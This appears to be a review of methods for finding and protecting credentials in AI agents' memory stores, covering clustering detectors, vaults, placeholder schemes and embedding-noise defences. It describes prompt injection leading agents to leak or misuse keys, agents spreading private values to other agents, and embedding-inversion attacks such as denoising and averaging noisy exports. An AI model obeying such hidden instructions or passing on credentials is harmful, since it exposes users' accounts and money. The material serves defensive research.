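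Other researchers have also improved results by adding a second stage. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) cites a combination of patterns and a language model that reached an F1 score of about 0.985 on source code. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used patterns to pick out 1,380 chat conversations, then a classifier to separate real secrets from dummy values. The classifier relied most on digits and entropy, so it would probably reject "bluegate", which has no digits.

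The same scanner can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on 194 credentials in web applications. The best had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 77.8%. Another had a precision of 78.4% but found only 20.6% of the credentials. A third raised 1,402 false alarms, because compressed web code is full of random-looking strings. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found that scanner rankings can reverse between artificial test cases and real code. The scanner with the worst precision on the artificial cases raised the fewest alarms on 292,527 lines of real Python code. An operator can't choose a scanner for an agent's memory from these scores without testing it on that agent's records.

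### How clustering could find them

Pattern matching and entropy checks both examine the credential itself. Clustering could use the words around it. Dana's key and Omar's password look nothing alike, but both appear in sentences about logging in, so an embedding model gives those sentences similar embeddings. The password itself contributes little to the embedding because passwords are typically short and have no clear meaning, as *MoPE* (2025) notes in explaining why it groups them by structure.

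The operator first reduces every record's embedding to a shorter list of numbers, perhaps 50 instead of 1,024. This helps because, with many dimensions, most records are about equally far apart, which makes groups hard to see. A clustering algorithm then finds regions where many records lie close together. HDBSCAN, a widely used algorithm of this type, works without a preset number of groups and marks isolated records as outliers.

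Suppose two records in the toy store belong to the same cluster if their similarity is at least 0.9. Records 1 and 2, the key and the password, have a similarity of 0.94, so they form a cluster. The timeout note has a similarity of 0.80 to the key and 0.54 to the password, so it is not in the cluster. Neither is the record on release notes.

The clusters have no labels yet. The operator can read a few records from each one, or add some known credentials and see which clusters they join, and then apply the label to the rest of the cluster. If Omar later saves "The wiki admin login is omar, then tuesday", with the embedding (1, 0, 0), the new record's similarity to record 2 is 0.96. The system assigns it to the credential cluster, even though it contains no string in a key format and its password is an ordinary word.

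The operator can quarantine a flagged record so that the agent can't retrieve it until someone has checked it, or redact the credential and embed the record again. The new embedding is necessary because the old one was computed from text that included the credential, though copies of the old one may survive elsewhere. Redaction also requires the credential's exact position in the text, which clustering doesn't provide. OpenAI (2026) describes Privacy Filter, a model that labels secrets within a text, and tested it on CredData by counting exact matches. An operator could run such a model on only the flagged records.

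Some evidence suggests that similar wording forms clusters. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) embedded short templates for personal details and clustered them with DBSCAN, the algorithm that HDBSCAN extends. Templates for the same kind of detail, such as "email:" and "EMAIL =", tended to form dense clusters, even across languages. But these were short fragments gathered to test code-writing models, not whole records. The researchers also discarded outliers as noise, which would be unsafe in a search for credentials because a credential in an unusual sentence may be an outlier.

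### LeakSealer

Nobody appears to have published a study that clusters memory records to find credentials. The closest work is *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025), which clusters pairs of queries and answers to find conversations in which a language model leaked personal information or responded to an attack. Any leak it detects has already appeared in an answer, whereas a stored credential may stay in memory for months before anyone retrieves it.

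LeakSealer joins each query to its answer and embeds the result as 1,024 numbers. It reduces these to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then to 10 with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. HDBSCAN clusters the reduced embeddings and selects exemplars, typical members from the dense centre of each cluster. A person labels the exemplars and every outlier as safe or unsafe, and LeakSealer copies the exemplars' label to the rest of their cluster.

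To check new conversations, LeakSealer trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. The classifier uses the 50-number embeddings because the UMAP step can't be applied directly to new items, and it takes much less computation to run than a second language model. When users start asking about new subjects, the operator can cluster the recent conversations and have a person judge the new exemplars.

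For leaks of personal information, the researchers built their own dataset of 1,048 labelled conversations. The system answered from 1,000 invoices, 1,000 prescriptions, 100 work emails and a few manuals, data sheets and scholarship rankings, all with invented identities. The only credentials they mention are passwords, which their program was set to request in about 8% of the emails, so there were probably about eight. The other methods in the table are language models that classified each conversation by following written instructions, including Llama Guard, which Meta built for such checks. The first two columns of scores are for sorting past conversations and the last two are for checking new ones.

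| Method | Past: precision | Past: recall | New: precision | New: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

LeakSealer found far more of the leaks than any of the language models. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.97 on new conversations, against 0.84 for Llama Guard. This measure summarises performance over all possible alarm thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

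The researchers also tested LeakSealer on two public datasets of harmful content. On new conversations from ToxicChat, which has 10,166 examples, it had the best F1 score, 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the next method. On OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 examples, it scored 0.74, behind three of the language models, the best of which scored 0.79. When LeakSealer sorted past ToxicChat conversations into clusters, 97% belonged to the majority class of their cluster. That is only about five percentage points better than putting every conversation in a single cluster, because about 92% of them were safe.

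The comparison on personal information favours LeakSealer. Its classifier was trained on 80% of the dataset and tested on the rest, while the language models had only instructions and a few examples. The researchers also put every question to the system twice, once with an instruction not to disclose personal information and once without. They then split the conversations at random, so the classifier had often seen a test question in training, though not always with the same answer. They used the dataset's labels in place of a human reviewer, who would make some mistakes in practice.

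One mistaken judgement by a reviewer can cause LeakSealer to mislabel many conversations. In an example from Panebianco and colleagues, 5,083 ToxicChat conversations formed 22 clusters and 393 outliers. The largest cluster contained 2,048 conversations, or 40% of the total, and LeakSealer would mislabel most of them if the reviewer misjudged the cluster's exemplars. The reviewer would also have to read all 393 outliers.

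### Where clusters and credentials don't match

Clustering groups records by subject, so it can miss a credential that is a small part of a record about something else. Suppose Dana's agent saves a summary of a long session, with nine sentences on release notes and one that contains the payments key. If the summary's embedding were the average of its sentence embeddings, rescaled to length 1, it would be (0.09, 0.07, 0.99). Its similarity would be 0.99 to the record on release notes but only 0.11 to record 1. The summary would join the cluster on writing, where nobody would look for a key.

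In any long record, the main subject is likely to outweigh one line, even though embedding models don't simply average sentences. The operator can reduce the problem by splitting records into sentences before clustering them. The sentence with the key would then have its own embedding, (0.80, 0.60, 0), next to the other credentials. Splitting multiplies the number of embeddings to compute and cluster, and it fails if the key and the words introducing it are in different sentences, as in "Here's the one for staging" followed by the key alone.

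The opposite error comes from text that discusses credentials without containing any. "Payments API keys for staging expire after 90 days" could easily have the same toy embedding as record 1, and no clustering method can separate two records with the same embedding. Real embeddings would differ a little, but a development team's memory may hold far more notes about keys (how to request one, which service rejected one, when to replace them) than actual keys. Those notes would all fall in or near the credential cluster. Pattern matching works much better here, because a sentence about expiry dates contains no string in the format of a key.

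The two methods make different errors, so an operator could benefit from using both. Within a credential cluster, a scanner could apply loose rules that would raise too many alarms elsewhere, such as flagging any unfamiliar word that follows "login" or "password". Outside the cluster, it could match only strict key formats, which would still catch the key in Dana's long summary.

### Twenty secrets in 10,000 records

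Credentials are probably rare in most memories, which makes false alarms a serious problem even for an accurate detector. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 records in a store contain secrets, and a detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records. It would raise 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

In general, if a share b of the records contain secrets, and the detector has recall r and false alarm rate f, then

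precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is as small as 0.2%, the false alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add two hits and bring precision to only 17%. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Secrets found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
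| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 13% | 18 | 1,297 | 1.4% |

The top row roughly matches what pattern scanners achieved on ordinary code. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, another popular scanner, each raised just over 0.2 alarms per 1,000 lines. The tests on bug reports suggest that the rate on memory records could be much higher.

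The bottom row comes from LeakSealer. Its precision, recall and accuracy on new conversations imply that about half of them contained a leak, and that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. With that many false alarms, it could reach a precision of 0.88 only because leaks were common in the test. An operator could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but recall would fall too. Clustering might also work better or worse on memory records than on conversations. Still, the 1% false alarm rate in the main example is an assumption that hasn't been measured, and it is optimistic for a clustering detector.

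Even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real secrets are rare enough. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TruffleHog over a large number of code repositories and had two security experts check a random sample of 2,000 alarms, with a third settling disagreements. Fewer than 3.4% were real secrets. Most of the rest were default values, placeholders, debugging information or repeated strings. Two rules, for GitHub and GitLab tokens, produced 72.4% of all alarms in the full scan. Many of these were triggered by the long identifiers that Git gives each saved change, which an agent that takes notes on code would also store in large numbers.

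### Ranking records for a second check

Supporters of clustering can reply that it only has to narrow the search, leaving the final decision to a slower, more careful check. In the main example, it reduces 10,000 records to 118 that contain 18 of the 20 secrets. This raises the share of records with a secret from 0.2% to 15%, which makes the slower check practical.

Argus shows what that check could look like. Its language models examine a suspected secret at three levels. They first check whether the string has the right format or contains a placeholder such as "username". They then read the surrounding text for signs that the string is only an example, and finally check whether anything else in the project uses it. The first two levels would apply directly to memory records, and the third might become a search for other records that mention the same service.

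On a test set with 57 real secrets and 40 lookalikes, Argus had 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall, which implies about two false alarms among the lookalikes, a rate of 5%. At the same rates, the second check would confirm 17 secrets and five harmless records among the 118 flagged records, so 77% of the final alarms would be real. The 5% may be too low for this group, because the clustering step would have selected the harmless records that most resemble credentials. However, a language model that reads the text should still reject a note about keys that contains no key.

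The operator could skip clustering and give all 10,000 records to the language model, but a 5% false alarm rate would then produce about 500 false alarms. Checking every record would also cost more. Argus analysed its 97 test repositories for $2.21, or just over two cents each. At that price, checking 118 records would cost less than $3 and checking the whole store would cost about $228, although short records should be cheaper to check than repositories. The saving matters more when the operator repeats the check as the memory grows.

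For keys from well-known services, a direct test can replace much of this judgement. Cankurt describes how Betterleaks can send a request with a credential it has found to see whether the service still accepts it. If the request succeeds, the key still works, and the operator knows to cancel it as well as delete it. A failed request doesn't prove that the key is dead, because the service may accept it only from certain addresses. The test also won't work for Omar's password unless the scanner can identify and reach the database it opens.

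A second check can't recover the two secrets that the clustering step missed, but the operator can reduce the risk of such misses by sending more records to the second check. If the 500 highest-ranked records contained 19 of the 20 secrets, the second check would confirm 18 of them, with 24 false alarms. Choosing the cutoff requires an estimate of how many secrets lie below it. The alarms don't provide one, so the operator can plant canaries, which are fake credentials in realistic records. If the system finds 45 of 50 canaries, its recall is probably near 90%, at least for credentials that resemble them.

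## The case for keeping credentials out of memory

A scan that finds 18 of 20 stored credentials leaves two behind, and the next chat may add another. Some researchers therefore argue that no searchable record should hold a working credential. The agent can still remember that a payments key exists and what it is for, but the key itself should be stored where it can't be searched by meaning.

An operator can keep credentials out of memory by replacing each one with a placeholder before embedding the text, and storing a protected table that links placeholders to their values. Alternatively, the agent can refer to a credential by name while a vault adds the real value to the outgoing request, so the model never receives it.

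With a placeholder, Dana's record might read "Payments API key for staging: API_KEY_1". Its embedding would still be close to (0.80, 0.60, 0), so her question would still retrieve it. Like deletion, the placeholder protects the key from all three attackers, who would get only the label. It also makes the key easier to replace, because Dana changes one entry in the protected table and the record stays correct. A memory that held the key itself would keep returning the old key.

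### SP-Mem, from writing to retrieval

Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) describe SP-Mem in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*. When a user sends a message, SP-Mem extracts short facts for a vector store and relationships for a graph of linked facts. It checks both for 37 types of private value and replaces each value it finds with something vaguer. A name becomes an alias, a card number keeps only its last four digits, a credit score of 785 becomes "very good credit", and a street address becomes a city and state.

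SP-Mem then divides its storage into three parts. The searchable memory holds the vaguer versions, a protected store holds the exact values, and a mapping layer links the two. A similarity search covers only the searchable memory.

When a new request arrives, a language model works out what information the task needs. If the task needs an exact private value, the agent asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, SP-Mem searches the sanitised memory, restores only the values that the task needs, and passes them to the model that writes the answer. If the user refuses, that model answers using the vaguer versions. Dana's question about the timeout might still retrieve the record about her key, but the record would not contain the key itself.

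The researchers tested SP-Mem on 100 invented users, each with 21 past conversations and 54 new requests. They counted how often an answer contained an exact private value that the task didn't need or that the user had refused to release. For requests that needed only the user's preferences, SP-Mem's rate was 0.33%, compared with 16% for a model that received the user's whole history each time. When users refused permission, SP-Mem's rate was 1.1% to 1.2%. The 16% baseline is extreme because an ordinary memory system gives the model only a few records at a time.

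The answers also stayed useful. In cases where private values were permitted or unnecessary, another language model compared answers in pairs and judged SP-Mem at least as good at completing the task as three existing memory systems 77% to 96% of the time. Against a model with the full history, the figure was 45% to 71%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Both ranges are inflated because they include ties, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict. SP-Mem used 26% to 31% as many tokens as the full history, slightly more than the other memory systems.

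None of the 37 types is a password or an API key, so an operator would have to add them and choose what to store in their place. Keeping the last four characters, as SP-Mem does for card numbers, would leave "gate" from Omar's "bluegate" in the searchable memory. It would also cut the possibilities for the eight random characters in Dana's key from 2.8 trillion to 1.7 million. A label that contains no part of the value avoids both problems.

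Permission is a weaker safeguard for a credential than for a home address. Once the owner agrees, the key enters the model's input, where a hidden instruction could make the agent disclose it. If a team shares one agent, the system must ask the key's owner for permission, because otherwise a teammate could approve their own request. Wang and colleagues did not test against attackers, and they acknowledge that an adversary might try to recover the sanitised values.

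### MemPrivacy and typed labels

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact private values out of the cloud service's memory. Before a message leaves the user's device, a small language model on the device finds private details and replaces each with a label for its type, such as EMAIL_1. The table of labels and values stays on the device. The cloud service builds its memory from the labelled text, and the device puts the real values back into the reply before the user reads it.

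MemPrivacy sorts information into four levels. The lowest covers ordinary preferences, which it leaves unchanged. The next two cover details that identify someone and details that could cause serious harm, such as medical records. The highest covers anything an attacker could use immediately to gain access, including passwords, API keys, session tokens and private keys. A user can choose to hide only the highest level.

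The researchers used 615 questions about invented users to measure how much accuracy three memory systems, LangMem, Mem0 and Memobase, lost when information was hidden. The table shows the share of questions each system answered correctly. The middle three columns give results with everything above the lowest level hidden, and the last column gives results with only the highest level hidden.

| Memory system | No protection | Asterisks | Labels without types | Labels with types | Labels with types, highest level only |
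|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% | 65.3% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% | 38.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to credentials, and it shows a loss of at most about two questions in 615. Types seem to matter because they show what kind of text was hidden. "Use PASSWORD_1 for the orders database" is still recognisable as a note about a login, but "use *** for the orders database" could refer to almost anything.

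The poor results for asterisks exaggerate the harm of deleting credentials. In that test, the researchers also removed names, addresses and medical details, and never put them back, so the systems could not answer questions about them. They did not report a test that replaced only credentials with asterisks.

MemPrivacy's largest model had a recall of 87% on the researchers' own benchmark and 95% on a second one, which contained only 22 items at the highest level. Each detection earned the average of three scores, for the text, the level and the type, and some types of text could earn partial credit, so these figures are not the share of credentials the model caught. The model took less than a second per message on the second benchmark, but the researchers timed it on a data-centre graphics processor, not a phone.

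As described, MemPrivacy restores values in replies that the user reads. This answers Dana's question about which key to use, but it doesn't let a cloud agent call the payments service for her. The agent would send the label API_KEY_1, which the service would reject. Something between the agent and the service has to replace the label with the key.

### Letting a vault attach the credential

A vault can keep credentials out of an agent's memory. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes and tests one, Corvic Security Vault. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, so the evaluation is not independent.

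An operator first creates a connector, which pairs a credential with the web address of the service it is for. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that address, software outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the request's header. Dana's memory could then contain the instruction "For payments on staging, use the connector payments-staging". Her agent could follow it, but a thief who stole it would need access to the vault to make use of it.

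The paper breaks the threat into five stages:

1. Someone puts a credential into a chat, a prompt or a configuration file.
2. The system copies it into conversation history, logs and memory.
3. A hidden instruction or an ordinary model error leads to its disclosure or misuse.
4. The credential authorises a harmful action, such as deleting data.
5. A long-lived credential keeps working for whoever has a copy.

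If no credential enters the agent's environment, the first two stages can't happen. Storing the credential in a vault doesn't prevent the fourth or fifth, because the agent can still use it and the vault doesn't shorten the life of a long-lived key.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran 16 checks with two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service, and all 16 had the expected result. GitHub accepted an authenticated request even though the code that sent it held no credential. The researchers found no credential in the environment's 20 variables or in 12 common file locations. Three websites that send back the requests they receive returned no credential, so the vault had not attached one to those requests. A call to OpenAI's service failed for lack of authentication, even with the GitHub connector active.

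The FRED connector kept its credential secret but didn't work, because the operator had configured the vault to put the key in the header and FRED requires it in the URL. Moving a credential into a vault therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can use it.

The researchers chose the checks themselves and describe the study as small, so the result of 16 out of 16 is not an estimate of how often the vault would work. They did not test redirects from an approved address to a different one, or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. Even an uncompromised service could return the key to the agent if its error message repeated the request's header.

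This vault also covers only web requests. Programs usually connect to databases another way, so Omar's password would need a different intermediary. This gap is substantial because database passwords made up more than a quarter of the secrets in Apiiro's count.

The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. They used their own judgement to score each threat's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two scores.

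| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Hidden instructions redirect the agent | 25 | 12 |
| Agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Attacker finds a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Attacker reuses a long-lived credential | 20 | 8 |
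| Logs or error messages reveal a credential | 16 | 8 |
| Operator configures a connector incorrectly | 9 | 6 |

### People will still paste keys

The drop in the score for pasted secrets from 25 to 4 looks optimistic. A vault gives Dana a better place for her key but doesn't stop her from pasting it into the chat, which is quicker than setting up a connector. The low score seems to depend on people using the vault.

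The researchers recommend a filter that blocks anything resembling a credential before it reaches the chat and offers a one-click way to create a connector instead. The filter can miss the same unusual passwords as a scan of old records, but it runs while the user is present. If it can't determine whether "bluegate" is a password, it can prompt Omar to confirm, and he can dismiss a false alarm with one click. When a key gets through anyway, Dana should revoke it and put its replacement in the vault, because she can't know where the original has been copied.

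The agent found Omar's password in a file, so a chat filter would not have detected it. The operator would also have to move credentials out of the files the agent can read. This takes more work than installing a vault, particularly in old projects where nobody knows which programs still depend on which files.

### What the detector misses

A more basic weakness of placeholders is that the system can replace only the credentials it recognises. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured this problem in teams of agents that pass work to one another. For example, one agent may be entitled to see a customer's account number while the agent it asks for help is not.

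Larger teams spread private information further. When the researchers ran the two-agent tasks with four to ten agents instead, a private value reached at least one of the added agents in 34% to 52% of scenarios. The agents passed these values on while doing their work, without any attacker involved, so a key that Dana gives to one agent could end up in another agent's memory.

The RECONS defence checks what each agent sends or stores. It looks for private values, decides which ones the recipient may see, and disguises or removes the rest. An account number becomes an encrypted string in the same format, a name becomes a pseudonym, and a language model rewrites sensitive descriptions.

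On 405 held-out test scenarios, RECONS cut leakage from 96.7% to 29.25%. Removing every detected value, regardless of recipient, cut it slightly further, to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures that recipients were entitled to, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. The preservation figures are based on only 303 authorised disclosures, and the difference between them came mainly from 10 scenarios.

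RECONS left 10,116 leaks, and in 9,657 of them (95.5%) it had never detected the value. In another 452, it detected the value but couldn't identify the recipient and fell back on a general rule. Only seven involved a value it had tried to disguise, and the researchers found no literal copy in any of those. Better disguises would therefore hardly reduce the total.

Most of the protected values were personal or business information, not API keys. The values most comparable to API keys were those with a recognisable format, such as account numbers. Of these, 23.3% still leaked, compared with 55.7% of sensitive descriptions.

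In an early test, the detector found 85.3% of formatted values in messages between agents but only 40.5% in text that agents wrote to memory. The memory entries were structured fields instead of sentences, so the detector may have had fewer surrounding words to use. Ogundoyin and Ikram later improved the detector, raising its recall for formatted values across all channels from 65.1% to 73.0%. Detection of local phone numbers rose from 19.6% to 99.3%, mostly because of one new pattern. Patterns should also improve detection of API keys with a known format.

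Even a very good detector is likely to miss something eventually. SP-Mem identified 99.2% of private values in its tests. If a detector did equally well on credentials and its errors were independent, it would have an 85% chance of catching all of the next 20. With a 95% detection rate, that chance would fall to 36%. Every miss would put a working credential into the searchable memory, where the protected table would not protect it.

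Supporters of vaults can reply that a credential that starts in the vault doesn't need to be detected, because the agent never receives it. The vault also holds the exact values, so the operator could search for them in everything the agent writes, which would catch "bluegate" as easily as a 40-character key. RECONS used a similar check on its rewritten text, rejecting any version that still contained the original value, and the number of suspect results fell from 67 to seven. But exact matching misses a password that the agent has encoded, and if Omar's wiki password is "tuesday", it raises an alarm whenever someone mentions the day.

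### Misuse without disclosure

A vault hides the credential, but the agent can still use it. Suppose the payments connector can issue refunds, and Priya asks the shared agent to refund one of her own orders. The agent names the connector, the vault attaches the key, and the payments service sends the money. Priya has misused the key without seeing it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. A hidden instruction in an email or web page could cause the same misuse.

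The vault still limits the damage. Someone who steals a key can use it from anywhere until the owner revokes it, while Priya can act only through the agent, and the operator can disable the connector. But the researchers' risk rating for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a credential that permits refunds still permits them when it is stored in a vault.

Their main answer is to give each credential as few permissions as possible. Dana's agent could use a key that reads staging data but can't move money, and a separate key for the few tasks that change something. *API Secrets* also recommends giving the agent the permissions of whoever is using it, instead of one powerful account for the whole team. If Priya then asked for a refund she couldn't issue herself, the payments service would refuse it. Matching the user's permissions doesn't help when a hidden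 instruction takes over Dana's own session, because the agent then has Dana's permissions.

For that case, the researchers recommend checks that don't depend on the model. Fixed rules could compare each request's address, action and user with a list of what the operator allows. A person could approve transfers, deletions and other serious actions. An instruction hidden in a document might cause the model to request a refund, but it couldn't change the rules. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also includes minimal permissions and narrowly scoped credentials in its basic agent design.

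A short-lived token, such as one that expires after an hour, is soon useless to anyone who finds it in memory. Expiry also limits the damage from pasted keys and from credentials that detection misses. It does little against misuse through the agent, because a hijacked agent can issue a refund within seconds, and the vault will supply a new token whenever the old one expires.

A vault also gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. An operator can restrict a vault more tightly than a memory, because nobody needs to search it by meaning. But Corvic's researchers did not verify how their vault encrypts stored credentials or which administrators can reach them.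 Short-lived tokens only partly make a stolen vault less useful, since it may also contain the long-lived credentials it uses to request new tokens.

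## What sanitised embeddings still reveal

Embedding sanitisation leaves the credential in the record but limits what an attacker can learn from the embedding, whereas a vault or a placeholder keeps the credential out of the record. Supporters and critics of sanitisation disagree mainly about how much it leaves exposed.

### Search works for attackers too

Suppose the agent's embeddings have 1,536 numbers and a length of 1, and the operator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number. Priya asks about the payments login. Before the noise is added, the record with Dana's key has a similarity of 0.80 to Priya's question, and the next closest record has 0.55.

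The noise has a length of about 0.01 × √1,536 ≈ 0.39. It points in a random direction, which in 1,536 dimensions is nearly always close to a right angle with the embedding, so the noisy embedding has a length of about √(1 + 0.39²) ≈ 1.074. Cosine similarity divides by this length, and both scores shrink by the same factor:

0.80 / 1.074 ≈ 0.745

0.55 / 1.074 ≈ 0.51

The noise also shifts each score at random, typically by 0.009. The gap between the two records is still 0.23, about 18 times the typical random change in that gap, so their order almost never reverses. Priya's query still returns the record and the key in it. A minimum similarity of 0.75 would now exclude the record, but the same noise lowers the scores of Dana's questions, so the operator would have to lower the minimum for her questions to keep returning results.

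Enough noise would hide the key from Priya. With a standard deviation of 0.177, the noise is about seven times as long as the embedding, and a record that scores 0.55 has a 16% chance of outranking the key, which scores 0.80. If the store held 10,000 records scoring 0.55, about 1,600 would outrank the key. Dana would get the same useless results, because the noise is in the records and affects everyone who searches them.

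Other methods hinder Priya even less. A secret rotation leaves every similarity unchanged, and in an encrypted search the operator's software decrypts the scores for anyone using the agent. A defence that preserves search for users also preserves it for an attacker with the same access. The main exception is a scheme that gives each group of users its own secret transform.

### The text beside the embeddings

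An attacker who can read the text column doesn't need to search. Bodea and colleagues found no mention of protecting this text in the papers they reviewed, although three apply or discuss encryption. They ran their search in July 2025 and left out preprints less than a year old, so the review doesn't cover later proposals. CAPRISE, the 2026 scheme that combines scaling with bounded noise, does encrypt the source files.

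Encrypting the text is ordinary database practice and would protect a stolen backup if the decryption key was stored elsewhere. It wouldn't stop Priya, because the agent has to decrypt a record before the language model can read it. The strength of the embeddings' protection doesn't matter much until the text is encrypted, when they become the easiest remaining source for a thief.

### Removing the noise

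Most tests of noise as a defence use an attacker who ignores the noise, rather than an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence the operator uses and designs the attack around it. Elaasar and Lopes, for instance, explicitly exclude attackers who can remove noise from an embedding.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, DAEI, in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. The attacker has only noisy embeddings of the hidden texts, but can collect training examples by submitting other texts to the embedding service, which returns noisy embeddings of those too. The attacker knows that the noise is Gaussian and can estimate its size, σ, by submitting the same text repeatedly. With 768-number embeddings, ten repeats are enough to estimate σ to within about 1%.

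In this setting, vec2text's corrector compares the stolen embedding with the embedding of its latest guess, and both contain noise. With σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of 0.28 in each embedding and 0.39 in the difference between them. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the final corrections, which matter most for a credential, are the least reliable.

DAEI first passes each noisy embedding through a denoiser, a small neural network that estimates the original. Normally, a developer would train such a network by comparing its output with clean examples, which this attacker doesn't have. The researchers instead used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula from statistics that estimates the denoiser's error from the noisy data alone. For a noisy embedding y with d numbers and a denoiser h, the estimate is

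‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

The first term measures how much the denoiser changes its input. In the second, div h(y) adds up how strongly each output number responds to a small change in the matching input number, which penalises a denoiser that copies the noise.

The formula gives the correct error for two trivial denoisers. The first returns its input unchanged, so the first term is 0 and the divergence is d. The estimated error is dσ², or 0.077 for an embedding of 768 numbers, which is the squared length of the noise left in the embedding. The second always returns zeros, so the estimate is ‖y‖² − dσ². For an original of length 1, this averages 1, which is also the true error. A good denoiser must score below 0.077, which requires learning what embeddings of real text usually look like.

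The researchers then trained the inverter on denoised embeddings and adjusted the two networks together. In the correction loop, they denoised both the stolen embedding and the embedding of each guess. The table compares the results on GTR-base and GTE-base, another freely available model, with σ = 0.01. Word and phrase overlap are scored from 0 to 1.

| Stolen embeddings and attack | GTR-base: phrase overlap | GTR-base: word overlap | GTE-base: phrase overlap | GTE-base: word overlap |
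|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary vec2text | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Noisy, vec2text trained on clean embeddings | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Noisy, vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Noisy, DAEI | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

On GTR-base, DAEI recovered 78% of the phrase overlap that vec2text achieved without noise. Retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings helped much less. This casts some doubt on the results for SPARSE, which aims noise at sensitive words, because Tsai and colleagues retrained vec2text in their main test but did not add a denoiser. DAEI would need some changes before it could be tested on SPARSE, because its training formula assumes Gaussian noise and SPARSE's noise has a different shape.

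The researchers trained DAEI at σ = 0.01, and it still reached a phrase overlap of 0.40 when they doubled the noise to 0.02. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, the same amount of noise had cut vec2text's phrase overlap to 0.01, so adding noise looked like an almost complete defence. The two studies used different texts, but a gap this large suggests that the earlier result was mostly due to the weakness of vec2text as an attack.

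Results also varied with the kind of text. On Python programming examples, which DAEI had not seen in training, phrase overlap rose from 0.19 to 0.51, compared with 0.67 for clean embeddings. On news articles, it rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but even clean embeddings gave only 0.10.

### Passwords and keys under noise

Wang, Cui and colleagues did not test credentials or report how often DAEI recovered a text exactly. The denoiser removed 29% of the squared error on GTR-base, leaving an error vector about 84% as long as the original noise vector. That was enough to recover much of the wording of ordinary text. It may help little with a random key, because a denoiser relies on patterns typical of embeddings and a random key doesn't follow them.

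A common password is easier to recover, because the attacker can still guess it from a list of 10 million. Suppose DAEI recovers the rest of Omar's record, and the attacker can embed the record with each guess filled in, without adding noise. The attacker can then compare each result with the noisy embedding, but can pick out the right password only if changing the password moves the record's embedding far enough relative to the noise.

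If every wrong password moves the embedding by 0.1 (a similarity of 0.995), then with noise of σ = 0.01 about three of the 10 million candidates would match better than "bluegate", few enough for an attacker to try them all on the database. If each moves it by only 0.05, about 62,000 would match better, and a limit on failed logins would probably stop the attack. Both distances are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published measurements for passwords.

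The operator can accidentally weaken this defence by adding fresh noise to every export. Averaging n noisy copies of the same embedding divides the noise by √n, so an attacker with 25 exports can reduce it to a fifth. "Bluegate" would then stand out clearly at either distance. The operator can prevent this by adding the noise once and exporting the same noisy embedding each time.

*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured the trade-off described earlier for noise with a formal privacy guarantee. With Gaussian noise calibrated to a privacy budget of ε = 1, search quality (NDCG@10) was at most 0.011, so search barely worked. Search quality matched that of Kurilenko's own method only when the noise was reduced to ε = 32,768, and at that level someone with the original embeddings could link at least 99.5% of the noisy ones to their originals. A thief wouldn't normally have the originals, but could have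 a backup from before the operator added noise.

Feng and colleagues attribute the limits of such defences to the close link between an embedding and its text. This explains why ordinary wording can still be recovered after noise is added, but not whether a random key can be.

### Learning a secret rotation from known records

If a system sanitises embeddings with a secret transform, an attacker who knows both the original and transformed versions of a few embeddings can work out the transform and reverse it for all the others.

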